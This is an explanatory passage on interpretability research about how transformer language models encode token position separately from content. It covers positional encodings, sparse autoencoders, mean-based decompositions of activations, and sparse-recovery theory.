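# Separating position from content in transformer activations

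## Position, content and sparse autoencoders: the background

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token, a transformer keeps a vector, a long list of numbers that it updates layer by layer to predict what comes next. The vector has to hold at least two sorts of information, content and position. Content includes which token this is, what it means in context, and what the text is about, while position is where the token is in the sequence. Researchers who study how these models work often analyze the vectors with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites a vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Ideally, each direction matches one property that a person could name. Position is a difficult test of this ideal because every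 token has a position, and because position is tied to content in ordinary text, where titles come first and signatures last. How well an SAE separates the two depends on the model, the layer, and the definitions of "position" and "separate".

### What happens to a token inside a transformer

GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, is a convenient example because it is small and public. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, its standard configuration has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, accepts up to 1,024 tokens at once and represents each as a vector of 768 numbers. The model first looks up a stored vector for each token, called the token embedding. Each later layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer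 Circuits*.

Because layers only add to the stream, whatever one layer writes stays there unless a later layer writes its negative. Layers can also keep their outputs separate by using different subspaces, or sets of directions in the 768-dimensional space. The individual coordinates have no special role because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, rotating the whole stream along with the matrices that act on it would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Anyone looking for position in the stream therefore has to look for directions and cannot expect to find it in a single coordinate.

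Each layer of the usual design has an attention part and a feed-forward part (often called the MLP). The attention part moves information between tokens through several heads that work in parallel. Each head multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The dot product of token *i*'s query with token *j*'s key gives a score, and the softmax function turns token *i*'s scores into weights that add up to one. The head then takes the weighted sum of the tokens' values, multiplies it by a fourth learned matrix, and adds the result to token *i*'s vector. In GPT-2 and its successors, a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. The feed-forward part then processes each token's vector separately.

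Queries and keys determine where information comes from, and values determine what information is moved. Elhage and colleagues stress that these functions are separable. For example, a head that always attends to the previous token uses position to choose its source, then copies content from it. The residual stream then contains the information that the previous word was *court*, which is content selected by position.

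### How order gets in

The attention formula does not refer to token order. In *Position Encoding in Transformers*, Li (2026) writes this as $\mathrm{Attn}(PX) = P\,\mathrm{Attn}(X)$, where $P$ is any reordering of the input tokens $X$. Reordering the tokens reorders the outputs in the same way but doesn't otherwise change them. With this kind of attention alone, "dog" would get the same vector in "dog bites man" and "man bites dog". Causal masking, which stops tokens from attending to later ones, breaks this symmetry, but Li notes that it supplies a direction and no fine measure of distance. Designers therefore usually add a position signal, and where they add it largely determines what an SAE on the residual stream could find.

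GPT-2 has a second table, with one learned vector for each of its 1,024 positions. The stream for token $x_i$ at position $i$ starts as

$$h_i = e(x_i) + p_i ,$$

the token embedding plus the position embedding. Designers call this a learned absolute encoding. The original transformer of 2017 did the same with fixed sine and cosine waves in place of the learned table. At the input, then, position and content form a plain sum. They meet again as soon as the first attention head computes a score. Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, give the expansion: the product of $(e_i + p_i)$ and $(e_j + p_j)$, with the query and key matrices in between, breaks into four terms, which match content with content, content with position, position with content, and position with position. A head can weight any of them.

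Relative position biases are added to the attention scores, not to the residual stream. T5, a Google model from 2020, adds a learned number to each score that depends only on the head and the distance between the two tokens. It groups distances into brackets, which are narrow for nearby tokens and wide for distant ones. ALiBi, a simpler scheme, subtracts a penalty proportional to the distance.

Rotary encoding (RoPE), which Su and colleagues introduced, also works inside attention. It splits each query and key into pairs of coordinates and treats each pair as a point in a plane. For a token at position $m$ it rotates the query by an angle $m\theta$, and for a token at position $n$ it rotates the key by $n\theta$. Since undoing one rotation and applying the other leaves only the difference,

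$$(R_{m\theta}\,q)^\top (R_{n\theta}\,k) = q^\top R_{(n-m)\theta}\,k ,$$

the score depends on the two contents and the offset $n-m$. A query at position 510 and a key at position 507 give the same score as the same two vectors at positions 10 and 7. Different pairs of coordinates turn at different speeds, fast ones to tell neighbours apart and slow ones for long distances. Models normally leave the values unrotated.

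| Encoding | Where position enters | Examples in Li's survey |
|---|---|---|
| Learned absolute | Added to the residual stream once, at the input | GPT-2, GPT-3 |
| Relative bias | Added to attention scores | T5; BLOOM (ALiBi) |
| Rotary | Rotates queries and keys in attention | Llama, Gemma, Qwen3 |
| Partly rotary | Rotates one part of each query and key, leaves the rest | DeepSeek-V3, GLM-5 |
| No explicit encoding | Implicit, through recurrent layers whose memory decays | Kimi K3 |

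Li's survey, which runs to August 2026, finds that openly documented language models have mostly used rotary encoding since 2022. GPT-2 offers the cleanest conditions for an experiment because anyone can look up the exact position vector added to each token's embedding, but few newer models share its design, so results from GPT-2 may not apply to them.

Rotary models have no position information in the residual stream at the input, but later layers can add it, since attention weights depend on position and attention outputs go into the stream. Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026), in *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, traced this process in vision transformers, which treat an image as a grid of patches much as a language model treats text as a row of tokens. They shuffled the image patches while keeping the position signal in place, so that only position could make neighbouring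 places look alike, and measured how closely the similarity between two vectors tracked the distance between their places on the grid. In models with absolute embeddings, similarity tracked distance from the start. In four rotary models, this relationship began at floor level and reached 68 to 100% of its peak after four blocks. Rotations supply only offsets, so absolute location had to come from a landmark, which turned out to be the edge of the image. After four blocks, simple classifiers could read off the row or column of a border patch with 95 to 100% accuracy, against 14 to 56% for interior patches.

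The rotary score also mixes content and position. In one plane, it equals the product of the query's length, the key's length and the cosine of an angle. That angle is the sum of the angle between the query and key, which content sets, and the rotation, which position sets. The cosine depends only on this sum, so a change in content can shift the distance at which a head scores highest. Gopalakrishnan, Csordás and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" with Polar Coordinate Positional Embedding*, describe content and position as entangled in rotary encoding and report that this can hurt performance when a task requires a match on only one of them.

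### Absolute, relative and structural position

Studies that report on "position" often measure different things. Absolute position is a token's index counted from the start of the input. Relative position is the offset between two tokens. It is a property of the pair, so no single token's vector has to encode it, and a model can use it throughout without an SAE on the residual stream detecting it. Structural position is a token's place with respect to a boundary or within a structure, such as its distance from the start of the sentence.

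Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found both absolute and structural position in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model with rotary encoding. They took directions from SAEs trained on the model and correlated the activation along each direction with the distance from the beginning of the input, from the last newline and from the last full stop. Some directions tracked distance from the beginning of the input, and others tracked distance into the paragraph or sentence. The three are hard to tell apart by correlation because newlines and full stops tend to occur together. The researchers also inserted extra newlines purely as formatting, and the paragraph-tracking directions did not respond, which suggests that they track real paragraph breaks.

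A model can only detect where a real paragraph break falls by processing the text, so structural position is already partly a matter of content. Any method that sorts activations by token index also misses it. A sentence can start at token 40 in one text and token 900 in another, so averaging all the activations at index 40 mixes sentence starts with other positions and obscures the difference between them.

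### Features, superposition and dictionaries

Most work with SAEs assumes that models represent properties as directions. A feature is a property that the model represents, whether or not any tool has found it. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) defines a linear representation as one where each feature has its own direction and the activation vector is the sum of the directions of all features present, each scaled by how strongly the feature is present. GPT-2's input, a token vector plus a position vector, has this form.

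A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at right angles, but for vastly more that are *almost* at right angles. Superposition uses such directions to store more features than there are dimensions. Because the directions overlap slightly, a feature that is present also produces a faint trace of other features, which is called interference. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When all five were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon. Superposition works better when features are rare, because features that seldom occur together seldom interfere.

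Position does not fit this picture neatly. A model could represent it as rare properties, such as "stands at index 512", which is true of at most one token per text, or as a quantity that every token has, such as how far into the text it is. Sun and colleagues suggest that a signal the model always needs would naturally be represented by a fixed direction that is active nearly everywhere.

Undoing superposition means recovering both the directions and the amounts from the activation vectors alone, a problem statisticians call dictionary learning. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, stress how odd it is that this can work, because it requires reconstructing a long list of amounts from a much shorter vector, which is possible only if nearly all the amounts are zero. Solving the problem exactly is computationally intractable in general. They chose the SAE,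 an approximation that needs little computation, partly because it scales to billions of examples and partly because a more powerful method might recover information that the model itself cannot access.

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. For an activation vector $x$ it computes

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i .$$

Here $\sigma$ is a function that sets many entries to zero and lets no negative ones through. Each unit $i$ is a latent, with an activation $f_i(x)$ and a direction $d_i$, its atom, which is a column of the decoder matrix. (Many papers call latents "features" too, which blurs a fact about the tool with a fact about the model.) Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, train the SAE to minimise

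$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i \rVert ,$$

averaged over many activations. The first term is the reconstruction error and the second the sparsity penalty, with $\lambda$ setting the exchange rate. The factor $\lVert d_i \rVert$ closes a loophole, since otherwise the SAE could make every activation tiny and every atom long, and so escape the penalty without becoming any sparser.

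The common variants differ in how they enforce sparsity:

- L1, the version above, penalises the sum of the activations. As *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) explains, the sum stands in for a count of active latents, which is harder to optimise.
- TopK keeps the *k* largest activations for each input and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK applies the limit across a batch, so that some inputs can use more latents than others.
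- JumpReLU passes an activation through unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero, with a penalty on the number of active latents.

Neither term of the objective explicitly includes position, content or the model's output. Any separation of position and content into different latents is a by-product of training the SAE to reconstruct activations with few latents. The reconstruction is also incomplete. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model from Anthropic. Fewer than 300 latents were active per token on average, and they reported that the SAEs explained at least 65% of the activations' variance. The latents do not capture anything in the unexplained remainder, including any positional information there.

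### What "separated" can mean

The plainest meaning is that different latents carry position and content. Chughtai and Lau (2024), in *Understanding positional features in layer 0 SAEs*, state it exactly for GPT-2's input, where each activation is a token vector plus a position vector. They propose that every latent obeys

$$f_i(x_{\text{tok}} + x_{\text{pos}}) = g_i(x_{\text{tok}}) + h_i(x_{\text{pos}}),$$

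with either $g_i$ or $h_i$ equal to zero throughout. Each latent then depends on the token or on the position and never on both. In deeper layers nobody can write down the two ingredients, and one needs a statistic. The position share of a latent is the fraction of its variance that position alone explains: average the latent's activation at each position, take the variance of those averages, and divide by the latent's total variance. If every latent has a share near 0 or near 1, that looks like separation.

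The position share can be misleading for a conjunctive latent, which fires only for particular content at a particular position, such as the word "court" at index 5. If "court" makes up one token in a thousand at every index, the formula gives this latent a position share of about 0.1%. A share that low suggests a pure content latent, even though this one fires only at index 5.

Separation can also mean that position and content occupy different subspaces. If these subspaces are orthogonal, one can delete the position part of a vector by projection without changing the content part. How close a trained model comes to orthogonality has to be measured. Orthogonal subspaces are also a different property from separate latents. Two latents may respond to different things while their atoms are 60 degrees apart, and projecting out one atom's direction then removes a component of the other atom half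 as long as the atom itself. A model may also keep position and content in orthogonal subspaces while an SAE learns atoms that point partly into each.

The most demanding meaning concerns the model's output: changing position inside the model should alter whatever depends on position and leave the effects of content alone, and vice versa. Mannes and colleagues offer evidence for parts of this, again in vision models. In models with absolute embeddings, they trained SAEs after two blocks and screened for latents tied to particular rows or columns. In their main model, 20 of 3,840 latents passed, and most covered a band of one or two neighbouring rows or columns. After those 20 were zeroed, a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the activations) identified a patch's exact place 22.9% of the time, against 99.7% in the intact model and 99.1% after zeroing 20 random latents. Moving the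 positional latents' activations between patches, with the image unchanged, cut image classification accuracy by 24 to 31 percentage points across the models, so the models do use these latents. It is less clear whether the latents affect *only* position, because accuracy would also fall if the intervention had damaged some content. The cleanest separation was between rows and columns, since zeroing the latents for one left the probe for the other largely intact. Some positional information remained in the part of each activation that the SAE had failed to reconstruct, and when that part was added back, the probe's accuracy recovered to between 57 and 93%.

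### Why a mixed latent misleads

People usually name a latent by looking at the texts where it fires most strongly. Templeton and colleagues showed examples from the top 20 inputs for each latent and had Claude 3 Opus rate, from 0 to 3, how well the text at each activation fit the proposed description. Such ratings can establish that the concept is present when the latent fires, but they don't measure where in the text it fires. Suppose a latent responds to bridges, but only within the first hundred tokens. Every example would show a bridge, and the label "bridges" would get a perfect rating even though it omits the latent's dependence on position.

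The error matters when someone uses the latent. The purposes Bricken and colleagues list for a good decomposition include monitoring a network for a particular feature and changing its behaviour by changing a feature's value. A monitor built on the bridge latent would miss every bridge late in a long document. Someone who suppressed the latent to remove a topic might also disturb how the model keeps track of the opening of a text, and then attribute the resulting change in behaviour to the topic. The confusion is likely in ordinary text, because a latent for copyright notices and a latent for the first line of a file will fire in many of the same places.

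A latent that responds to both position and content can be an accurate description of the model rather than a failure of the SAE. A model sometimes has to represent which content fills which position (researchers call this binding), and it may combine the two in a way that no sum of a position part and a content part can express. In that case, a label that mentions only position or only content would be wrong.

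## Averaging over many texts to isolate position

A simple way to look for position in a model's activations is to average them over many texts. Averaging the vectors at index 40 over thousands of unrelated texts, for example, should largely cancel differences in wording and topic, leaving whatever the model represents about index 40 itself. The method needs no trained dictionary and works at any layer, so it gives a first picture of what an SAE would have to find. Song and Zhong (2024) applied it to four pretrained models in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*.

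### Splitting an activation into four parts

Let $h_{c,t}$ be the activation at position $t$ of text $c$ in some layer, with $C$ texts of $T$ tokens each. The decomposition is

$$h_{c,t} = \mu + \mathrm{pos}_t + \mathrm{ctx}_c + \mathrm{resid}_{c,t},$$

$$\mu = \frac{1}{CT}\sum_{c,t} h_{c,t}, \qquad \mathrm{pos}_t = \frac{1}{C}\sum_c h_{c,t} - \mu, \qquad \mathrm{ctx}_c = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t h_{c,t} - \mu .$$

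The global mean $\mu$ is common to all activations. The position vector $\mathrm{pos}_t$ is what activations at index $t$ share across texts, and the context vector $\mathrm{ctx}_c$ is what the activations of one text share across positions, such as its topic. The residual is everything else. Statisticians use the same arithmetic in two-way analysis of variance, usually on single numbers.

A case with two texts, two positions and one number per activation shows how it works:

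| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Text average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Text B | 5 | 11 | 8 |
| Position average | 3 | 7 | 5 |

The global mean is 5, the text effects are −3 and +3, and the position effects are −2 and +2. Their sums predict 0 and 4 for text A and 6 and 10 for text B. Each prediction is off by 1, and these errors are the residuals. They arise because moving from position 1 to position 2 adds 2 in text A and 6 in text B, while the position effects add the average, 4, in both. A position effect is additive if it is the same in every text. If it varies between texts, it is an interaction, and the decomposition puts the varying part in the residual. In this example, position accounts for 4 of the total variance of 14, text for 9 and the residual for 1, so the position share is 29%.

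The formula gives a nonzero position vector even for a model with no positional information, because differences in content never cancel completely in a finite average. The resulting error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of texts. With 6,400 texts, it is about an eightieth of the typical spread between texts at a given position.

### Position vectors in four models

Song and Zhong used 6,400 sequences from web pages (OpenWebText), Wikipedia (WikiText) and code (GitHub). For the pretrained models, each sequence was 512 tokens long. GPT-2 adds a learned position embedding at the input, as does BERT, an older Google model that fills in masked words and can attend in both directions. BLOOM, a multilingual model, uses ALiBi, and Meta's Llama 2 uses rotary encoding. Song and Zhong left out the first token of every sequence because it attracts so much attention that it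 distorts the measurements. The values below are averages across layers.

| Model | Texts | Estimated rank | Relative norm | Cosine, position with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenWebText | 11.4 | 0.84 | 0.05 |
| GPT-2 | WikiText | 11.7 | 0.76 | 0.04 |
| BERT | OpenWebText | 12.5 | 0.78 | 0.05 |
| BERT | WikiText | 12.6 | 0.76 | 0.04 |
| BLOOM | OpenWebText | 10.2 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| BLOOM | WikiText | 10.0 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
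| Llama 2 | OpenWebText | 9.4 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Llama 2 | WikiText | 8.7 | 0.07 | 0.32 |
| Llama 2 | GitHub | 8.7 | 0.21 | 0.19 |

The estimated rank is the number of dimensions that the position vectors occupy, excluding those that look like noise. It is roughly 9 to 13 in every model, although the activations have between 768 and 4,096 dimensions. About 500 position vectors in a dozen dimensions cannot all be nearly orthogonal, so an SAE with a separate latent for every index would need atoms that overlap heavily.

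The relative norm is a ratio of two operator norms, each of which measures the size of a set of vectors along the single direction in which they are largest. It compares the largest direction of the position vectors with the largest direction of the centred activations and ignores all the others, so it does not measure the proportion of the activation that is positional. Suppose that position has a variance of 4 along one direction and content has a variance of 1 along each of 767 others. The relative norm is then 1, but position explains only 4/771 of the variance, or about 0.5%. A value of 0.84 in GPT-2 means that position is among the largest single sources of variation.

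The averages also hide large differences between layers. In GPT-2 on web pages, the relative norm starts at 1.00, is still 0.97 after eight layers, and then drops to 0.63 after ten and 0.08 after the last. Song and Zhong suggest that the model no longer needs position once it is about to predict the next token. On code the norm starts to fall much earlier and is 0.49 after eight layers.

In Llama 2, the relative norm is already 0.03 to 0.04 at the input, where the model has not added any positional information. This gives an idea of how much comes from chance and from regularities in the texts. In most of the layers that the appendix lists, the relative norm is 0.06 to 0.08 on Wikipedia text, not far above the value at the input, but about 0.15 on web pages and 0.22 on code. The appendix also reports the stable rank, which divides the total squared size of the position vectors by their squared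 size along the largest direction. It is about 2 in most layers of GPT-2 and almost exactly 1 in many layers of Llama 2, which means that nearly all of the size in those Llama 2 layers lies along one direction. A few positions with very large vectors could produce this pattern, in which case the other eight or so dimensions describe much smaller differences.

### How orthogonal position and context are

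Song and Zhong conclude that position vectors and context vectors are nearly orthogonal, a property they call incoherence. The table supports this for GPT-2 and BERT, whose cosines of 0.04 to 0.05 are below the stated random baseline of about 0.1. The cosines are above the baseline for BLOOM (about 0.15) and for Llama 2 on all three sets of texts (0.19 to 0.32). At a cosine of 0.32, projecting out the position direction would remove about a tenth of the context vector's squared length. The standard deviations across layers are also large for BLOOM and Llama 2 (0.20 to 0.27), so some layers must be well above the average.

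The typical cosine between two random directions is about one over the square root of the dimension, or 0.036 in GPT-2 and 0.016 in Llama 2, so using a single baseline for all models makes the larger model's cosines look closer to chance than they are. The paper describes its measure as an average cosine in one place and as the maximum over all pairs in another. If it is an average, GPT-2's 0.05 is slightly above chance, but if it is a maximum over so many pairs, 0.05 is remarkably low. Llama 2's values are above chance on either reading.

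A deletion experiment suggests a similar difference between models. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, removed the two leading position directions from the residual stream at every layer and measured how much worse the model predicted ordinary text. For three sizes of GPT-2, the directions came from the position embedding table, and the loss rose by 0.4, 0.1 and 0.0 nats (a rise of one nat means the correct token gets about 2.7 times less probability on average). Pythia, an open family of rotary models, has no such table, so Wang estimated position vectors by averaging middle-layer activations over 32 sequences of 128 tokens, random except for a fixed start marker. Removing the top two directions raised the loss by 4.2 to 9.3 nats, while removing two random directions raised it by at most 0.2. Removing the leading position directions thus does little harm in GPT-2 but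 much more in Pythia. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-2's directions come from the input and Pythia's from the middle of the network, where the start marker may have contributed to the average.

A handful of models is too few to tell whether the positional encoding causes the difference, because BLOOM and Llama 2 also differ from GPT-2 in size and training data. Still, some of the theory on when a sparse dictionary can recover two sets of directions relies on near-orthogonality, and the evidence for it is weakest in rotary models, the kind most widely used today.

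The context vectors roughly reflect the context of the text they come from. In GPT-2, context vectors from the same cluster of documents have an average cosine similarity of 0.44, compared with 0.10 for those from different clusters. The grouping is much weaker in Llama 2 on Wikipedia text, where the averages are 0.60 and 0.47.

### A smooth curve

GPT-2's position vectors form a continuous curve, often a spiral, when plotted along the two directions in which they vary most. Neighbouring positions have similar vectors, and similarity changes gradually with distance. To measure this, Song and Zhong put the cosine between every pair of position vectors into a $T \times T$ table $G$ and expressed it as a sum of waves of different frequencies. For GPT-2, the ten lowest frequencies along each axis of the table accounted for more than 99% of the total.

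Their Theorem 1 connects this smoothness to the low rank. Let $F_k$ contain the $k$ slowest cosine waves over the positions. For position vectors scaled to unit length, there is a $k \times k$ matrix $B$ such that

$$\frac{1}{T}\left\lVert G - (F_k B)(F_k B)^\top \right\rVert_{\mathrm{op}} \le \frac{6}{(8k)^m}\,\max\bigl|\Delta^{(m,m)}\tilde G\bigr| .$$

Here $\tilde G$ is $G$ with mirrored copies attached to avoid edge effects. The operator $\Delta^{(m,m)}$ takes differences between neighbouring entries $m$ times in each direction, a discrete version of the $m$-th derivative. If the second differences ($m=2$) never exceed a constant $D$, ten waves reproduce the table with an error below $D/1000$. A smooth table is therefore close to a low-rank table built from slow waves.

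The theorem assumes smoothness and does not explain why training produces it. One possible source is language. When Song and Zhong trained a small transformer on addition problems written out as digits, the table of cosines was jagged, and low frequencies explained only about half of it. That model was over 99% accurate on sums of the length it was trained on but mostly failed on shorter ones.

An average over natural text also includes any content that tends to occur at a given index, so the smooth curve could reflect how texts usually unfold. Sequences of random tokens remove that possibility, and BLOOM still produced a similar curve on them, with low frequencies explaining 96% of the table. This suggests that the curve comes from the model rather than the text.

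A smooth curve is hard for an SAE to represent well, because the objective favours a few active latents with distinct directions, while neighbouring positions have nearly the same vector. A latent for a band of neighbouring positions would fit this geometry better than a latent for a single position, and Mannes and colleagues found such bands in vision models.

### Splitting the attention scores

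The decomposition also shows which attention heads use position. Setting aside the global mean, each activation is the sum of its position vector and everything else, $\mathrm{cvec} = \mathrm{ctx} + \mathrm{resid}$. If $W$ combines a head's query and key matrices, the score between a query at position $i$ and a key at position $j$ is

$$h_i^\top W h_j = \mathrm{pos}_i^\top W\,\mathrm{pos}_j + \mathrm{pos}_i^\top W\,\mathrm{cvec}_j + \mathrm{cvec}_i^\top W\,\mathrm{pos}_j + \mathrm{cvec}_i^\top W\,\mathrm{cvec}_j .$$

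Expanding the score at GPT-2's input, where the position and token vectors can be looked up, gives the same four terms. Averaging gives estimates of the position and content parts in later layers too.

Song and Zhong applied this to induction heads, which continue a pattern seen earlier in the text. If "Ada" appears again after "Ada Lovelace", an induction head at the second "Ada" attends to "Lovelace" and raises its probability as the next word. Usually, a head in an earlier layer has already copied into the vector for "Lovelace" the information that "Ada" came before it, and the induction head uses this information to find "Lovelace". In the heads they plotted, the position–position term dominated where attention went to a neighbouring token. The last term dominated where attention went to an identical token or the token after one. They infer that induction heads match tokens and do not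 rely on memorised distances. In GPT-2, Wang found from the weights alone that one previous-token head (layer 4, head 11, both numbered from zero) has the strongest such link to the keys of every induction head.

The last term still contains positional information, however. "Came after Ada" is a fact about relative position, but it holds at different indices in different texts, so it doesn't show up in the average at any one index. It remains in $\mathrm{cvec}$, along with topic and token identity. If the last term dominates, average absolute position is therefore not the main cause, but other kinds of positional information could be.

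In more than 43% of GPT-2's heads, the position–position score, calculated with the global mean included, was highest at the token's own position for over 80% of positions. The position vectors change smoothly, so nearby positions also score highly. Song and Zhong suggest that this explains why so many heads attend locally.

The four scores add up before the softmax, which exponentiates their sum, so each score acts as a factor in the final attention weights. A second theorem in the paper shows that near-orthogonality would let one matrix $W$ hold four smaller matrices, one for each pairing, that operate almost independently. The theorem requires each small matrix to be built from a few of the directions in the two sets. The error grows with the largest cosine between the sets, so the guarantee would be weaker in Llama 2, where the cosines are larger. Rotary models raise a further difficulty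 because the rotation makes even the content-content score depend on distance. *Deconstructing Positional Information* attributes this direct interaction to the encoding's product structure.

### Position in models that never add it

BLOOM and Llama 2 do not add position to the residual stream at the input, yet both have position vectors in later layers. In BLOOM on web pages, the relative norm of these vectors rises from 0.01 at the input to 0.14 after one layer. The causal mask is enough to create positional information, since models with no position encoding also develop it.

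In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (2022), Haviv, Ram and colleagues trained language models of up to 1.3 billion parameters without position encodings. The largest reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 13.10, against 13.05 with learned position embeddings. They also trained small classifiers to predict a token's position from its activation. The classifiers did no better than chance on the earliest activations, improved within four layers, and by the middle of the network did about as well as on the model with learned embeddings. The model also used this information, since shuffling the tokens before a given token raised the loss on that token from about 4 to about 11. A model that attends in both directions failed without encodings, with a perplexity of 147 instead of about 4. Haviv and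 colleagues conjecture that causal attention lets a model estimate how many tokens precede the current one.

Positional information need not appear in an average. *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (Chi, Fan and colleagues, 2023) analyses an untrained model with random inputs and no positional encodings. Its attention is almost uniform, so the output at position $m$ is roughly the average of $m$ independent vectors. The mean of that output is zero at every position, so every position vector would be zero. But the variance is proportional to $1/m$, so a classifier could still estimate position from the size of the activations. After training, the lowest layer still followed this pattern closely, while higher layers departed from it.

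*Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy, 2025) describes another signal that averages miss. Nearby tokens in a text, such as tokens 20 and 21, draw on almost the same earlier tokens, so their activations are more similar than those of distant tokens. In small models for tasks such as addition and reversing digits, a score for this pattern rose from chance (about 0.5) to 0.8 or more after one layer, both before and after training. In the trained models, the size of the activations was a less reliable guide to token order than their similarity.

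Without a positional encoding, position vectors can arise only if attention is uneven. *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that uniform attention in the first layer gives every position the same mean. Suppose instead that each token carries a 0 or a 1 with equal probability and that a head attends to a 1 whenever one is available. The first token can attend only to itself, so its mean output is 0.5. The second token's mean is 0.75, the third's is 0.875, and later ones approach 1. The first few positions therefore have distinct means, while the rest have nearly equal ones.

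This matches what Dong and colleagues observed in versions of the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama model that they trained further with different encodings. After the first layer, only about the first four positions had distinct position vectors. By the seventh layer, all positions did. In a version where each token could attend only to the last 512 tokens, the number of positions with distinct vectors grew by 512 per layer, as expected if the signal spreads from the beginning of the text.

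They also removed the position vectors of the first four tokens from the information that attention passes on. In the model without encodings, the position vectors of tokens after index 256 then bore no resemblance to the originals (cosine similarity −0.18). Removing everything except position from the same four tokens left those later vectors almost unchanged (0.998). Three larger rotary models behaved similarly but less uniformly, with the cosine falling to 0.21 in Llama-3-8B, 0.54 in Yi-9B and 0.74 in Qwen1.5-7B.

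The evidence for the rotary models is weaker than it appears from these numbers. When Dong and colleagues removed both the position vectors and the global mean from the first tokens, the damage was much smaller. In Llama-3-8B, the cosine stayed at 0.75 and perplexity rose from 6.7 to 17, compared with over 1,000 when the mean remained. If the loss of positional information were the whole cause, removing the mean as well should not reduce the damage. The first tokens receive so much attention that an unsuitable vector there probably disturbs the entire text. The evidence that the first tokens act as anchors is strongest in the model without positional encodings, where both versions of the test destroyed the later position vectors.

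More recent work separates two routes by which absolute position enters rotary models. One is the softmax, which makes attention weights depend on the index even when the scores depend only on distance. If all scores are equal, for example, the second token gives each available token half of its attention and the hundredth gives each a hundredth. *Behind RoPE* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves that the mask can create position-dependent attention patterns even in a model with no parameters, and that these tend to favour nearby tokens. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* argues that over many layers the mask can also bias attention towards early tokens, because later layers keep drawing on versions of those tokens that include more context.

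The other route is through the first token, which can attend only to itself. If every text starts with the same marker, the activation there is the same in every text. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri, 2026) confirmed this in Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, where the activation there was identical across eight texts and around 14 times as long as a typical activation. Later tokens that attend to the marker receive a fixed vector, scaled by an amount that can depend on their position.

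Ruscio and colleagues measured how much of the variation in attention is explained by absolute position once every distance has its own free parameter. The average across heads was 1 to 2%, but it reached 25 to 31% for the first five positions. Removing the causal mask reduced the average to between 9 and 35% of its original value, depending on the model. They attribute the remainder to the residual stream. This is valid only if removing the mask from a model trained with it changes little else. In Llama-3.2-3B, replacing the marker's embedding removed 40% of that remainder at the earliest positions.

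Part of the apparent effect of position at index 0 comes from the identity of the marker there. When the researchers moved the marker to index 8, the concentration of attention moved with it. Averaging at index 0 cannot separate the marker's effect from that of position, which is a good reason to exclude the first token, as Song and Zhong did. A single direction also cannot represent position as a whole. Projecting out the direction that best predicted a token's index reduced the positional effect on attention in Llama-3.2-1B by only 3%, less than the 17% reduction from switching off 52 random heads.

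### What averages leave out

Unless a model is designed to keep position and content in separate streams, averaging can recover only the part of position that is the same in every text. Suppose a coordinate is +1 at one position and −1 at another in text A, and the signs are reversed in text B. Every position average and every text average is zero, so the decomposition assigns the whole pattern to the residual, even though the coordinate depends entirely on position within each text. Rare combinations of position and content also end up mostly in the residual. If a model represents "the word *court* at index 5" with strength 1, and one text in a thousand has that word there, the average at index 5 rises by 0.001 and the other 0.999 goes into that text's residual.

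The residual also contains ordinary content, because a context vector is an average over a whole text and can represent the topic but not which word is at each position. Song and Zhong note that the residual is not negligible, that it includes token-specific information, and that they did not study it thoroughly. Each text supplies only one activation per position, so a large residual could consist of token identities, which don't undermine the separation of position and content, or of real interactions between the two. Distinguishing these possibilities requires placing the same token at many positions or using a method that can respond to particular combinations of position and content, such as an SAE.

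## What theory says about separating the two with a sparse dictionary

A sparse dictionary can represent rare combinations of position and content, which an average over texts cannot, because any combination that recurs can have its own atom. But the dictionary could therefore fill up with combinations and have no atom for position or content alone. Mathematicians studied when a sparse sum has a unique solution long before SAEs were trained on language models, and their results give a first idea of what to expect.

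### When only one sparse code fits

Suppose that a researcher already has the right dictionary, that every atom has length one, and that an activation is a sum of $k$ atoms in unknown amounts. The researcher can be sure of the code only if no other combination of $k$ or fewer atoms gives the same vector. A sufficient condition is

$$k < \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\right),$$

where $\mu$, the mutual coherence, is the largest absolute cosine between two different atoms. Kutyniok (2011), in *Data Separation by Sparse Representations*, credits the strongest general form of this result to a 2003 paper by Donoho and Elad. Under this condition, minimising the sum of the absolute amounts gives the same code as searching for the fewest atoms, so the sum can safely stand in for the count.

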